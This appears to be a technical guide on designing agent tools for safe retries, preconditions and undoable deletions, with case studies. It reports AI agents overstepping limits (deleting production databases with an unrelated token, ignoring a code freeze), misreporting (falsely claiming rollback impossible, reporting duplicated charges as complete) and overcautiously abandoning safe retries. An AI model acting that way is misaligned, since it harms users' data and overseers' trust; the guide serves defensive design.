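A shop that makes forty small refunds a day would find it tiresome to confirm each one. The company therefore lets the account owner set an allowance, such as £20 per refund and £100 per day, within which the agent can act alone. An agent that split £480 into 24 refunds of £20 to get around the limit would have to stop after five.

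The approval screen only works if the bookkeeper reads it. She might expect a refund notice, see the right bakery and approve the refund with her thumbprint without checking the amount. For any refund above the allowance, the company could hide the agent's figure, ask her to enter the amount herself and refuse the refund if the two differ. But this takes longer and only works when she knows what the amount should be, so the company does it only for refunds of more than £1,000.

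## Repeated, delayed and out-of-date requests

Suppose the invoicing company also offers `charge_invoice(invoice_id, amount)`, which charges a customer's saved card. The bookkeeper asks the agent to collect the £480 that Harbour Bakery owes on invoice 2107. The agent makes the call, and thirty seconds later the host returns "Request timed out".

The agent can't tell from this whether the bakery has paid. If the request never reached the service, the agent should send it again. If the service charged the card and the connection dropped before the reply arrived, sending it again charges the bakery another £480. The request may also be waiting in a queue, and the charge will go through a minute from now. The company's own software has the same problem when it passes an approved refund to the payment company and gets no reply.

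### Checking before trying again

The obvious remedy is a read-back, in which the agent reads the data after a write to check whether the change took place. Here the agent would call `list_charges(invoice_id)` and repeat the charge only if it isn't in the list.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper, a layer of software between an agent and its tools, that performs this check. The researchers ran one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, 300 times on two tasks with simulated tools that sometimes timed out, returned old data or completed only part of the work. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicated actions from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other.

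The comparison exaggerates the wrapper's benefit, because the researchers told the agent without it to retry directly and to leave out idempotency keys (explained below). The paper calls the reductions significant in every setting, but its table gives p-values above 0.05 in two of the six (0.0502 and 0.0622). In a smaller follow-up, agents duplicated actions in about 28% of runs when they checked and then retried, and in about 20% when they checked and never retried. The agents that never retried also completed more tasks. The difference in duplication may be due to chance, but a retry after a careful check can still go wrong.

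A check that reads data back after a write also has to cover the whole intended result. In one of the tasks, a half-finished write could leave an invoice row with fields missing, and checking only that the row existed would not have caught this.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested agents' recovery on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and injects a fault into a chosen write. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models and compared each outcome with a complete record of what the services had done. A duplicate charge counted even if the agent later refunded it.

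When the service completed a write but its reply was lost, the six frontier models duplicated the write in 0.5% of episodes and two weaker models did so in 18%. The frontier models nearly always read the data back before acting. When the service completed the write but misleadingly returned error 500, the general code for a server fault, the duplication rates rose to 8% for the frontier models and 47% for the weaker ones.

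The models avoided some duplicates because their instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, the duplicate rate across six models rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a model could resolve by reading back the current state, mostly because the weaker models checked less.

### A request that is still on its way

If the charge is waiting in a queue, `list_charges` correctly returns nothing, so the agent sends the charge again and both go through. In LIMBO, when a request timed out and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the frontier models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. The rate ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

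Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. If the request has vanished, the agent has to send the charge again to finish the task, say within a time T of the timeout. If the request is only late and will take effect after a delay δ, the agent sees the same timeout, and its reads return the same results until the late charge appears. So if δ is longer than T plus the time new data takes to appear in reads, an agent that acts only on what it observes sends the second charge before it can see the original, and the bakery pays twice. A cleverer model can't avoid this, because it can't tell the two cases apart in time.

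The proof leaves the agent two options. The agent can ask a person instead of finishing the task alone. Or, if the provider guarantees that a request takes effect within a known time or not at all, the agent can wait that long, read the data and then decide.

Li tested the effect of waiting by adding software that held back each retry. With the fixed 90-second delay, waiting two minutes before the check led to the right outcome in 99% of episodes. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour led to the right outcome in only 84%, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes.

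When agents were left to themselves, all 123 that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using tools whose documentation listed how long new data takes to appear. They waited that long after the error, without knowing when the original request would take effect.

A read tool that can't see pending requests can lead to more duplicate writes than having no read tool. Agents duplicated 13% of the writes they had no way to check, compared with 28% to 31% of those they could check. Without a read tool, the frontier models usually asked the simulated human operator, who always knew the truth, but when they had one, they relied on it. Similarly, when software was supposed to check on its behalf, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less often and duplicated 71% of late requests instead of 50%.

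A provider can remove much of this uncertainty. The invoicing company could refuse to start a charge more than a minute after receiving the request, and state that limit in the tool's description. It could also offer a status call that distinguishes "in progress" from "not received". *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of agents' decisions after timeouts, uses a status call that reports that an action didn't happen only when the attempt has ended and can no longer take effect.

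### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Tools can declare this property with MCP's `idempotentHint`. Marking an invoice as paid is naturally idempotent, but charging a card isn't. An idempotency key is a unique label on a request that lets the service carry out the request at most once, however often it arrives.

Suppose the agent sends the £480 charge with the key `k-7f3a`. The service then handles each request like this:

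- **First arrival.** The service finds no record of the key for this account. It stores the key with the arguments and the status "in progress", charges the card and then stores the result.
- **Repeat while the charge is running.** The service replies that the charge is in progress and does nothing else.
- **Repeat after the charge has finished.** The service returns the stored result without charging the card again.
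- **Repeat with changed arguments.** If the same key arrives with an amount of £528, the service refuses. Returning the old result would suggest that it had charged £528.
- **Repeat after expiry.** Services usually keep keys for a limited time, such as 24 hours. After that the service no longer recognises the key and charges the card again.

The service has to look up the key and reserve it in one indivisible step. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, simulated a service that checked only for finished requests with the same key. A single retry could cause a duplicate if it arrived while the original was still running, because the service found no match and let both finish. A database can prevent this with a uniqueness rule on the key, which lets only one of two simultaneous requests store it.

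Expiry matters more for agents than for ordinary programs, because an agent may pick up an unfinished task days later. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that an expired key doesn't justify a retry. They also list what a provider has to declare before software can plan a safe recovery, including how long keys last, how far reads lag behind writes, how long an accepted request can stay pending, and whether a response means that the request has finished or only arrived.

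Idempotency keys work where read-backs fail because the agent doesn't need to find out whether an earlier request took effect. Every copy of the request carries the same key, so the agent can resend it until it gets an answer, and at most one copy takes effect.

Idempotency keys also protect against the network delivering the same request to the service twice. The agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check. Frontier models duplicated 74% of such writes in LIMBO, with little difference between models. Only a key that the agent attached in advance could have prevented the duplicates.

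In LIMBO's ordinary setup, only two of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Li then let all of them accept one and described the new argument in each tool's description. Four models, three of them frontier models, attached keys in 98% of episodes, and their overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rates for particular faults were:

| Fault | Six frontier models, few keys | Four models, few keys | Four models, keys on every write |
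|---|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | 0.5% | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading error 500 | 8% | 21% | 6% |
| Request still in flight | 56% | 61% | 9% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 74% | 7% |

Wang's AFT-Bench, the comparison of interfaces described earlier, gives independent support. When the service did the work but lost the reply, interfaces with protections such as keys reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points across Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 37.5 to 76.4 points, and the benefit was smaller for the GPT model. When Wang repeated the test on a SQLite database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicates and the protected ones produced none.

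### Who should create the key

The duplicates that remained in LIMBO came from agents that misused keys. Among late requests, agents resent the original key 432 times and caused no duplicates. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, so adding one to the retry couldn't prevent a duplicate, and 68% of those cases ended in one. Twice an agent invented a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both times the service carried out the action twice.

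Models also vary in how reliably they reuse the valid key. Liu and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a timed-out request with a valid key, and in some versions also showed an unrelated key. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the valid key every time. GPT-5.6 Luna reused it in 39 of 40 decisions when the unrelated key was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". A provider should therefore avoid showing more than one key in a response.

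Making the key a required argument would prevent agents from leaving it out, but not from changing it, so it is better for the service to issue the key itself. The invoicing company's `preview_token` for sending invoices nearly works this way already, since the service refuses a used token. If the service returned the original result instead, an agent could safely repeat the call after a timeout.

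Software between the model and the service can also cause duplicates. Many programming libraries automatically resend requests that time out, without notifying the model. In LIMBO, every action happened exactly once in 72% of episodes, but adding automatic retries reduced this to 50%. A provider that publishes its own library should have it attach a key before it retries a request.

Agents that are too cautious about retrying can leave work undone. Retinraj told two OpenAI models to perform an action exactly once, then simulated a timeout in which the action had not taken place. The service recognised repeated keys, so a retry was safe, but the agents completed only 39 of 576 recoveries. Most stopped without trying again. They completed all 576 when the task included two more sentences, one explaining that "exactly one" referred to the final effect, however many attempts it took, and the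 other setting out the recovery steps. In a separate test with only the explanation, agents completed 276 of 288 recoveries. A tool's description can include a similar sentence, such as "Repeating this call with the same key never charges the card twice."

A key doesn't show whether the agent still has permission to act. For example, the account owner might turn off card payments between the original attempt and the retry. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) tested recovery rules, without a language model, on 42 histories in which an agent's authority could change while an outcome was uncertain. Retrying with the same key passed in 31, and checking against a retained record of earlier actions passed in all 42. If the original request never started, the service should check the caller's permission again before running the retry.

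### Writes based on old information

An agent can also do harm with a single request if its information is out of date. Suppose it reads invoice 2107 to change the due date. While the model is working, the bookkeeper corrects the amount from £480 to £430. The agent's tool then saves the whole invoice with the new date and the old amount, overwriting her correction.

Agents are prone to acting on out-of-date information because a model needs time to decide. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) reports that agents operating web browsers act on a page seconds, and sometimes longer, after reading it.

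A precondition is a condition sent with a write. If it isn't met, the service refuses the write. In HTTP, a service can send a record with an `ETag`, a label that changes whenever the record changes. The program sends the label back with its update in the `If-Match` header. If the record has changed in the meantime, the service returns error 412, "Precondition Failed", without changing anything. A model usually sees only a tool's arguments and results, not HTTP headers, so the invoicing company returns a version number from `get_invoice` and requires it as an `expected_version` argument in `update_invoice`.

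The service must compare the versions and save the change in one step, or another edit could happen in between. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the same reasoning to pairs of tools. If an agent checks something with one tool and acts on it with another, combining the tools removes the gap between the check and the action. `charge_invoice` should therefore check the outstanding balance itself, even if the agent has just read it.

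A tool that rejects a request should help the agent reconsider it. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system in which several agents edit the same files. When the system rejects an out-of-date write, it returns the current text and the changes since the agent's last read, and briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. An agent could still copy the new version number and resubmit its old text. If `update_invoice` accepts only the fields the agent wants to change, resubmitting a new due date can't replace a newer amount with the old one.

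Preconditions also protect against some repeated requests. If an update succeeds but the reply gets lost, the record's version has already changed, so the service rejects the retry. But the agent may conclude that somebody else edited the invoice, fetch the new version and apply its change again. Setting the same due date twice does no harm, but adding a £10 late fee twice would charge the customer £20. A request to add a fee therefore needs an idempotency key as well as a version.

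The 50-point fall in unsafe changes that Wang measured came from tests with out-of-date records and withdrawn permissions. Wang counted a refusal as correct when the task's rules required one. A benchmark that rewarded only completed updates would have penalised the safer interface. The SQLite test had a similar result, with three unsafe changes under the weaker interfaces and none under the stronger ones.

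### What the agent reports afterwards

The agent is unlikely to tell the bookkeeper about a double charge. LIMBO's main experiment produced 1,279 episodes with at least one duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. In 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. The service has a record of both charges, so when it makes a second charge for the same customer and amount within an hour, it can mention the earlier one in its response.

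Wang tested the related problem of a tool's reply being wrong about whether the action had succeeded. Interfaces that let agents check the resulting data reduced false final claims by 27.8 percentage points on average. The reduction was 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already avoided false claims by wording its reports cautiously.

### What a better model can fix

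Better models already avoid many of these errors. They read the data back after a lost reply, they are less likely to assume that an error 500 means the request failed, and some avoid making claims without enough evidence. Li estimated how much each factor contributed to the differences in duplicate rates. For faults that a read-back could resolve, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation and the tool's design for 30%. For late requests and double deliveries, the model accounted for 8% and the tool's design for 81%.

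Model behaviour makes some difference even on late requests, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 shows. Agents that never resent the request almost never caused a duplicate. But they could only leave the question to a person or report the outcome as uncertain, and an agent working overnight may have nobody to ask. To finish the job safely without help, an agent needs a key or a guaranteed time limit, which only the provider can offer.

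Like AFT-Bench, LIMBO injects its faults, so its results don't show how often faults happen in real services. If one write in a thousand met a fault, with LIMBO's mix of faults, keys would reduce duplicates in a million writes from about 280 to 40. If faults were rarer, the benefit would shrink in proportion. But adding keys is mostly one-time work, and for card payments even a few double charges are worth preventing.

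### Reworking `charge_invoice`

The company splits the tool in two. `prepare_charge(invoice_id)` returns the amount due and a `charge_id`, which serves as the idempotency key. The service keeps only one open `charge_id` per invoice, so an agent that loses track and prepares the charge again gets the same `charge_id`. `charge_invoice(charge_id, amount)` accepts only identifiers that the service has issued. It rejects expired identifiers instead of treating them as new requests, and it rejects the call if the invoice has changed since the agent prepared the charge.

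After the timeout, the agent repeats its call and receives this:

```json
{
  "charge_id": "ch_5wd8k2tn",
  "status": "completed",
  "charged_by_this_call": false,
  "amount": "480.00",
  "currency": "GBP",
  "invoice": "2107, Harbour Bakery",
  "first_received": "2026-11-20T10:42:07Z"
}
```

The card was charged only once, and the agent can tell the bookkeeper when. If the service had still been processing the charge, it would have returned the status `in_progress` and a time after which the agent could ask again.

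For refunds, the company sends the `refund_id` to the payment company as the key. If the reply gets lost, the company's software resends the same request for as long as the payment company keeps the key. After that, the software looks up the refund in the payment company's records and, if the result is still unclear, asks an employee to investigate.

A key covers only retries of the same request. If the bookkeeper opens a new chat the next day and asks the agent to collect the money from Harbour Bakery, the agent will prepare a new charge. The service will refuse it because the balance is zero. Payment reminders have no balance to check, so the company limits them to one per invoice per day unless the account owner sends another from the website.

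## Deletions and changes that can be undone

An agent can delete the record for the wrong Harbour Bakery with one well-formed, up-to-date request. If both bakeries have closed, none of the invoicing company's checks will catch the mistake, so someone has to be able to undo the deletion.

A soft delete hides data but keeps it restorable for a set time, called the retention period. In a database, this can take as little as one extra column. To delete a customer, the tool writes the current time into a column called `archived_at` instead of removing the row, and the service's ordinary queries skip any row with a value there. Clearing the column restores the customer. When the retention period ends, a scheduled job purges the row, removing it permanently. If a programmer forgot to exclude archived rows from one query, the service could send payment reminders to deleted customers, so the company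 puts that filter in a database view that all its other code reads from.

The process is longer for a whole disk. Railway, the application host mentioned earlier, added a hold window for project deletions in March 2025 (*Changelog #0230*, 2025) and later for volumes, the disks where its customers' programs keep their data. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes the steps. When a user deletes a volume in the dashboard, the service checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second proof of login if the user has set one up. It then records a deletion time 48 hours ahead, emails the administrators and starts a background process that waits. If somebody cancels, the process restores the volume. If the process hits an error, it clears the deletion time, which leaves the volume in place, and reports the fault.

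However, one branch of the simplified code in that post deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't specify a delay, or if the identifier of the user or the change is missing. Under fail-safe defaults, missing information would lead to the delay instead.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. In April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, which held its customers' live data.

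Reports disagree on the date of the deletion. The founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on a Saturday that it happened "yesterday afternoon", one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. That makes it Friday 24 April. An article reproduced in AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. The entry in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April, three days after the deletion.

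The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume. It found a token in an unrelated file and sent Railway's API a single `volumeDelete` request. The volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

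#### What let the error through

Six weaknesses had to line up, some in PocketOS's setup and some in Railway's:

1. The rule against destructive commands was only text in the agent's instructions. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the rule clearly didn't stop the call.
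2. The token was in a file the agent could read. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes that Crane himself drew criticism after the incident.
3. The token allowed far more than its purpose, which was adding and removing web domains. Crane writes that Railway had no scoped tokens. Abdelwahab replies that it had tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but that the creation page steered people towards access to the whole account. By his description, those limits cover where a token works, and only the tokens for third-party apps also limit what it can do. A narrower token for managing production domains might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume.
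4. The request didn't name an environment. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume in one environment, but `volumeDelete` takes only the volume's identifier. The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If the request had required an environment, the service could have compared it with the volume's actual use.
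5. The API deleted at once, without the dashboard's 48-hour delay. The guide did warn that the call "will permanently delete the volume and all its data".
6. The backups disappeared too. Crane concluded from Railway's documentation that they were stored on the volume itself. Abdelwahab writes that the old API call also deleted the backups' entries in Railway's system, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard.

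#### The recovery, and customers who had none

Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. He also mentions "disaster backups", which Railway keeps at another site in case its hardware or data centres fail, but doesn't say whether the recovery relied on them.

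Railway had given other customers less hope of recovering deleted volumes. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* using the same API call to delete the wrong one of two conflicting volumes. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to deletions in the dashboard. The thread ends without a recovery. In *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, davidmreed described losing a volume through Terraform, a program that sets up servers from a written description, and learned that Railway couldn't recover volumes that users had deleted. In spring 2026 an employee told grygoriiperkhun9075 (2026), in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing (dab15672-ba39-4628-9ee4-9b3258156be3)*, that Railway kept no automatic snapshots or backups of volumes.

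These replies are hard to reconcile with the disaster backups. Perhaps Railway keeps those copies only for its own emergencies and support staff don't offer them. Customers can't rely on a recovery that took special effort in one well-publicised case. The replies also show that Railway's staff knew about the gap between the dashboard and the API before PocketOS lost its data.

#### What Railway changed

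Within a week, Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through the API, according to its *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026). Abdelwahab adds that the company now also delays deleting the backups and will review how it presents token permissions. Crane had also asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete and for published recovery times, but Railway promised neither in these announcements.

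The delay applies to deleting a volume, not to deleting the data inside it. In May, docrocket-mad asked for help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* after an SQL command emptied a live database. According to the pinned reply, this case differs from PocketOS because nobody had deleted a volume. In August, a customer with a similar loss learned in *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore* (2026) that Railway had no automatic snapshot to restore because it doesn't manage the databases it hosts.

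Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery for PostgreSQL* describes an optional feature that restores a database to any second in the past seven days from a continuous log of its changes. Users have to switch it on before they need it, so undo isn't the default for data inside a database.

### Backups that a deletion can't reach

A backup helps against a mistaken deletion only if the deletion doesn't remove the backup too. Railway's *Backups* explains that the company's backups are copy-on-write, meaning they share unchanged data with the volume they back up. This saves storage but makes the backups depend on the original. In November 2026 the same page still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

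Copies in several places don't help if one command deletes them all. *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund in 2024. The fund had replicated its data across regions, but that didn't stop the deletion, and it recovered using a backup with another company.

The invoicing company therefore sends a nightly copy of its database to an account with a different provider. The credential for this job can add copies but can't delete or overwrite them, so a mistake in the main system can't remove earlier copies.

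### An undo that people and agents can find

The longer window soon caused confusion. In August, a Railway customer, meirelon, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway's command-line program printed "deleted" and the API returned `true`, but the volume was still there. Railway was keeping the volume for 48 hours, but meirelon assumed the deletion had failed and tried five times in all. The customer suggested the message "queued for deletion — retained for 48h".

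An agent could easily delete the same item twice. Many file managers and email programs permanently remove an item if it is deleted again while in the trash. A service for agents should instead return the existing deletion and its expiry date.

Restoring a volume was no easier. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), an anonymous customer tried to recover a volume by attaching it to a running program. The command reported success, but the volume stayed frozen and the customer lost the data, which came from a development system. The way to restore it was through a link that Railway had emailed to the administrators. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 got a production database running again on a volume that was awaiting deletion, but the deletion was still scheduled.

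Both customers tried an ordinary operation when they needed a special one. A service can avoid this by refusing to attach a volume that is awaiting deletion and naming the restore call in the error, or by treating the attach request as a restore and cancelling the deletion. Agents should be able to call restore as they would any other tool. An emailed link is still useful for telling a person about a deletion that an agent didn't mention.

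### How long to keep deleted data

In 2026, services differed in whether deletions could be undone by default. Replit, which builds and hosts applications, keeps databases after customers delete them, and Roboflow, a computer-vision company, does the same with projects (*Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, 2026). NetApp's storage systems have a recovery queue for deleted volumes, but Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that a deletion on its cloud service can't be undone.

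| Provider | What the user deletes | Default retention | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akamai | Volume | None | Not possible |
| NetApp | Volume | At least 12 hours | From the recovery queue |
| Railway | Volume | 48 hours | Emailed link |
| Replit | Production database | 7 days | Through support staff |
| Roboflow | Project, version or workflow | 30 days | Dashboard, API, Python library or command line |

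Storage cost probably explains part of the spread in recovery windows. If a provider's customers delete 100 GB a day, the provider has to keep 200 GB of deleted data for a 48-hour window and 3,000 GB for a 30-day window. Deleted data may also use up customers' plan limits. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on Railway's free plan couldn't deploy a replacement because the deleted volume still counted towards the plan's limit, and Railway offered no way to purge it early. Providers could avoid this by not counting deleted data towards a customer's limit, up to some maximum.

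The recovery window also has to be long enough for somebody to notice the deletion. PocketOS noticed its loss immediately because its customers couldn't work, but a missing customer record is much harder to notice. If an agent deletes a customer's record on 1 December and the bookkeeper next looks for it when she sends invoices on 31 December, a 30-day window ends that day. The invoicing company's records take up little space, so it extends the window to 45 days.

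### Undoing an edit without undoing other people's work

Soft delete can't restore a field that an agent has overwritten, so the service also keeps a version history, saving each state of a record along with who changed it and when. Restoring an old version should add a new version with the old contents and keep the versions in between, so that a mistaken restore can also be undone.

Restoring a whole record can also erase later work by others, as the recovery experiments described earlier showed for files and databases. `undo_change(change_id)` should therefore reset only the fields that the agent changed, and only if they still hold the values the agent wrote. Otherwise the tool should report the conflict and leave the record unchanged.

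It's safer to restore a whole database alongside the running copy than to overwrite it. Railway restores a backup to a new volume and leaves the previous one in the project, detached, and it puts a point-in-time restore into a separate service. Someone still has to merge the two sets of data. PocketOS's customers kept working over the weekend with a database from three months earlier, so the recovered copy would have lacked whatever they entered after Friday.

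### Compensating actions

Restoring a service's data can't reverse effects outside that service. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

When an agent's action can't be reversed exactly, a provider can offer a compensating action that offsets its effect. *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, describes splitting a long job into steps and pairing each step with a compensating one. If the fourth step fails, the software compensates for the third, the second and the first, in that order.

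When an agent issues a wrong invoice, the company doesn't delete it, because the customer may already have entered it in their accounts. Instead, the `issue_credit_note(invoice_id)` tool creates a second document that cancels the first, and both stay on record. The service allows only one full credit note per invoice, since an agent that retried the correction would otherwise credit the customer twice.

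No later action can undo a disclosure, such as one bakery's account statement emailed to the other. The service can only delay the disclosure, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes and offering a `cancel_send` tool during that time. This helps only if somebody notices the mistake before then, and it delays every correct email by ten minutes.

### Purging on purpose

Some deletions have to be permanent. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept in its own law, people can have a company erase their personal data without undue delay, and the company normally has a month to respond. A 45-day recovery window is too long for that, so the service needs a way to purge data without waiting when someone requests erasure. But UK businesses must keep their VAT (sales tax) records for six years, so when a customer who is a sole trader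 requests erasure, the service erases contact details, notes and saved cards but keeps the invoices that the law requires.

Restoring a backup would bring the erased details back, so the company keeps a list of the identifiers it has purged, stores it apart from the backups, and uses it to repeat the purges after every restore.

An agent that can purge data can also make its other mistakes impossible to undo. Roboflow's users can empty the Trash at any time to delete its contents immediately, and separate permissions control who may trash or restore items. Removing the purge tool isn't enough if an agent can get the same result by shortening the retention period, deleting backups or closing the account. Railway's API guide, for example, lists a call for deleting a backup alongside the one for deleting a volume. All such calls should require the purge permission, and a token that can archive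 a customer shouldn't include it.

### Reworking `delete_closed_customer`

The company replaces this tool with `archive_customer` and `restore_customer`, and gives agents no tool for purging. `archive_customer` takes the same signed reference and postcode as before. It still rejects customers with an invoice from the past twelve months, because archiving active customers would interrupt their invoices and reminders. A person no longer has to close the account first. The company added that rule to protect seasonal customers, but an agent that archives one by mistake can now restore it.

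Suppose the agent archives the wrong one of two closed bakeries. As in the earlier deletion example, the service returns the customer's address and an undo identifier, and now also the number of reminders it has paused. The bookkeeper sees the address in the agent's summary and tells the agent she meant the other bakery. The agent calls `restore_customer` with the undo identifier. The service restores the customer and its invoices and resumes the reminders from the next due date, without sending any it skipped. Calling the tool again changes nothing. An agent can restore only what it archived through the same connection, so a planted instruction can't make it restore a customer that the owner deliberately removed.

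If nobody restores the customer, a scheduled job purges it after 45 days. The owner gets an email a week before the purge listing what the job will remove. She can purge a customer immediately for an erasure request, but only on the website and after logging in again with her fingerprint. The agent tools connect to the database through a role that can set `archived_at` but can't delete rows, so an error in the tools' own code can't purge anything either.

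## Keeping development agents away from production systems

The invoicing company's programmers also use an agent to work on the service's code and database. That work sometimes requires dropping a table or overwriting every row, so the company can't refuse all such commands. But it can make sure they run only on data nobody needs. Programmers have long built and tested software in a development environment, separate from production, the system that customers use. An agent needs the same separation, and a written instruction to stay out of production doesn't provide it.

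### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent more than a hundred hours building an app with Replit's coding agent and posted about it daily. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his post of 18 July, in which he wrote that the previous day had ended with the agent deleting the production database.

Lemkin and Replit agree that the agent deleted production data. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote on 20 July that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. The details are less certain. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and calls "production" a grand term for what it regards as a pet project.

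The agent reported that it had run `npm run db:push` without asking. In projects like this, the command usually changes a database's tables to match the definitions in the code, and it can drop tables that the code no longer lists. The agent also reported the size of the loss as 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, repeats both figures in *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*.

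Two weaknesses let the command reach live data. The app had a single database for both testing and live use, which SaaStr admits nobody there had realised. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, but it existed only as text in the conversation. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr adds that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. To do so, a platform would have to refuse new releases and withdraw the agent's write permission until a person ended the freeze.

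The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes a feature, launched about two months earlier, that restored code and database together, and The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation covered database rollback. Masad explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claims (*AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure*, 2025).

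A provider can reduce this risk with a tool that lists the available restore points from the service's own records. An agent that calls it doesn't have to guess, and a person can check the same list.

### What Replit changed

Masad announced that Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically. He also promised a planning mode in which the agent can't change code, and a fix that makes the agent search Replit's documentation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported the split as a beta feature, with plans to extend it to secrets, logins and stored files. It also said that the deletion happened without rollback, which Lemkin's posts contradict.

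Every Replit app now uses separate databases for development and production. The agent edits the development database and can't modify the production one, according to Replit. Publishing an app normally creates its production database, and the published app connects to it through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`. This setting has a different value in development, so the same code works with either database. For most apps, the agent can still view live data through a read replica, a copy that is updated from production and accepts no other changes.

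Some older apps took longer to separate. A copy of another user's app could keep using the original's development database, even after publication. Replit scheduled the shutdown of these shared databases for 8 June 2026. SaaStr had understood that Replit would move existing apps without their owners having to do anything, but owners of these copies had to export and publish any data that wasn't already in their own development database.

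### Changes that arrive by publishing

The agent can't edit production directly, but its work still gets there:

1. The agent adds, removes or alters tables and columns in the development database.
2. The owner publishes the app. Replit compares the structure of the two databases and writes the commands that would make production match development.
3. It flags changes that could remove data, and lets the owner test the app on a copy of production with the changes applied.
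4. After the owner approves, it runs the commands on the live database.

If the agent drops a column from the development database on Tuesday and the owner publishes on Friday, the release deletes the live column and everything in it. A person must now approve that deletion, which is a large improvement on July 2025. But many of Replit's users aren't programmers and may not know whether the app still needs the column.

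Comparing database structures does not distinguish a renamed column from a deleted column and an unrelated new one. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a Replit blog post, says that Replit calculates the differences only at deployment, so developers can make changes freely until then. If an agent renames `due_date` to `payment_due`, the comparison finds one column missing and one new column. Replit asks the owner to confirm the rename, and without confirmation the live due dates are lost.

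When publishing an older app on Replit, an owner can also choose to copy the development data into production. Replit warns that this overwrites anything already there, so an owner who turns the option on by mistake could replace real customer accounts with test accounts.

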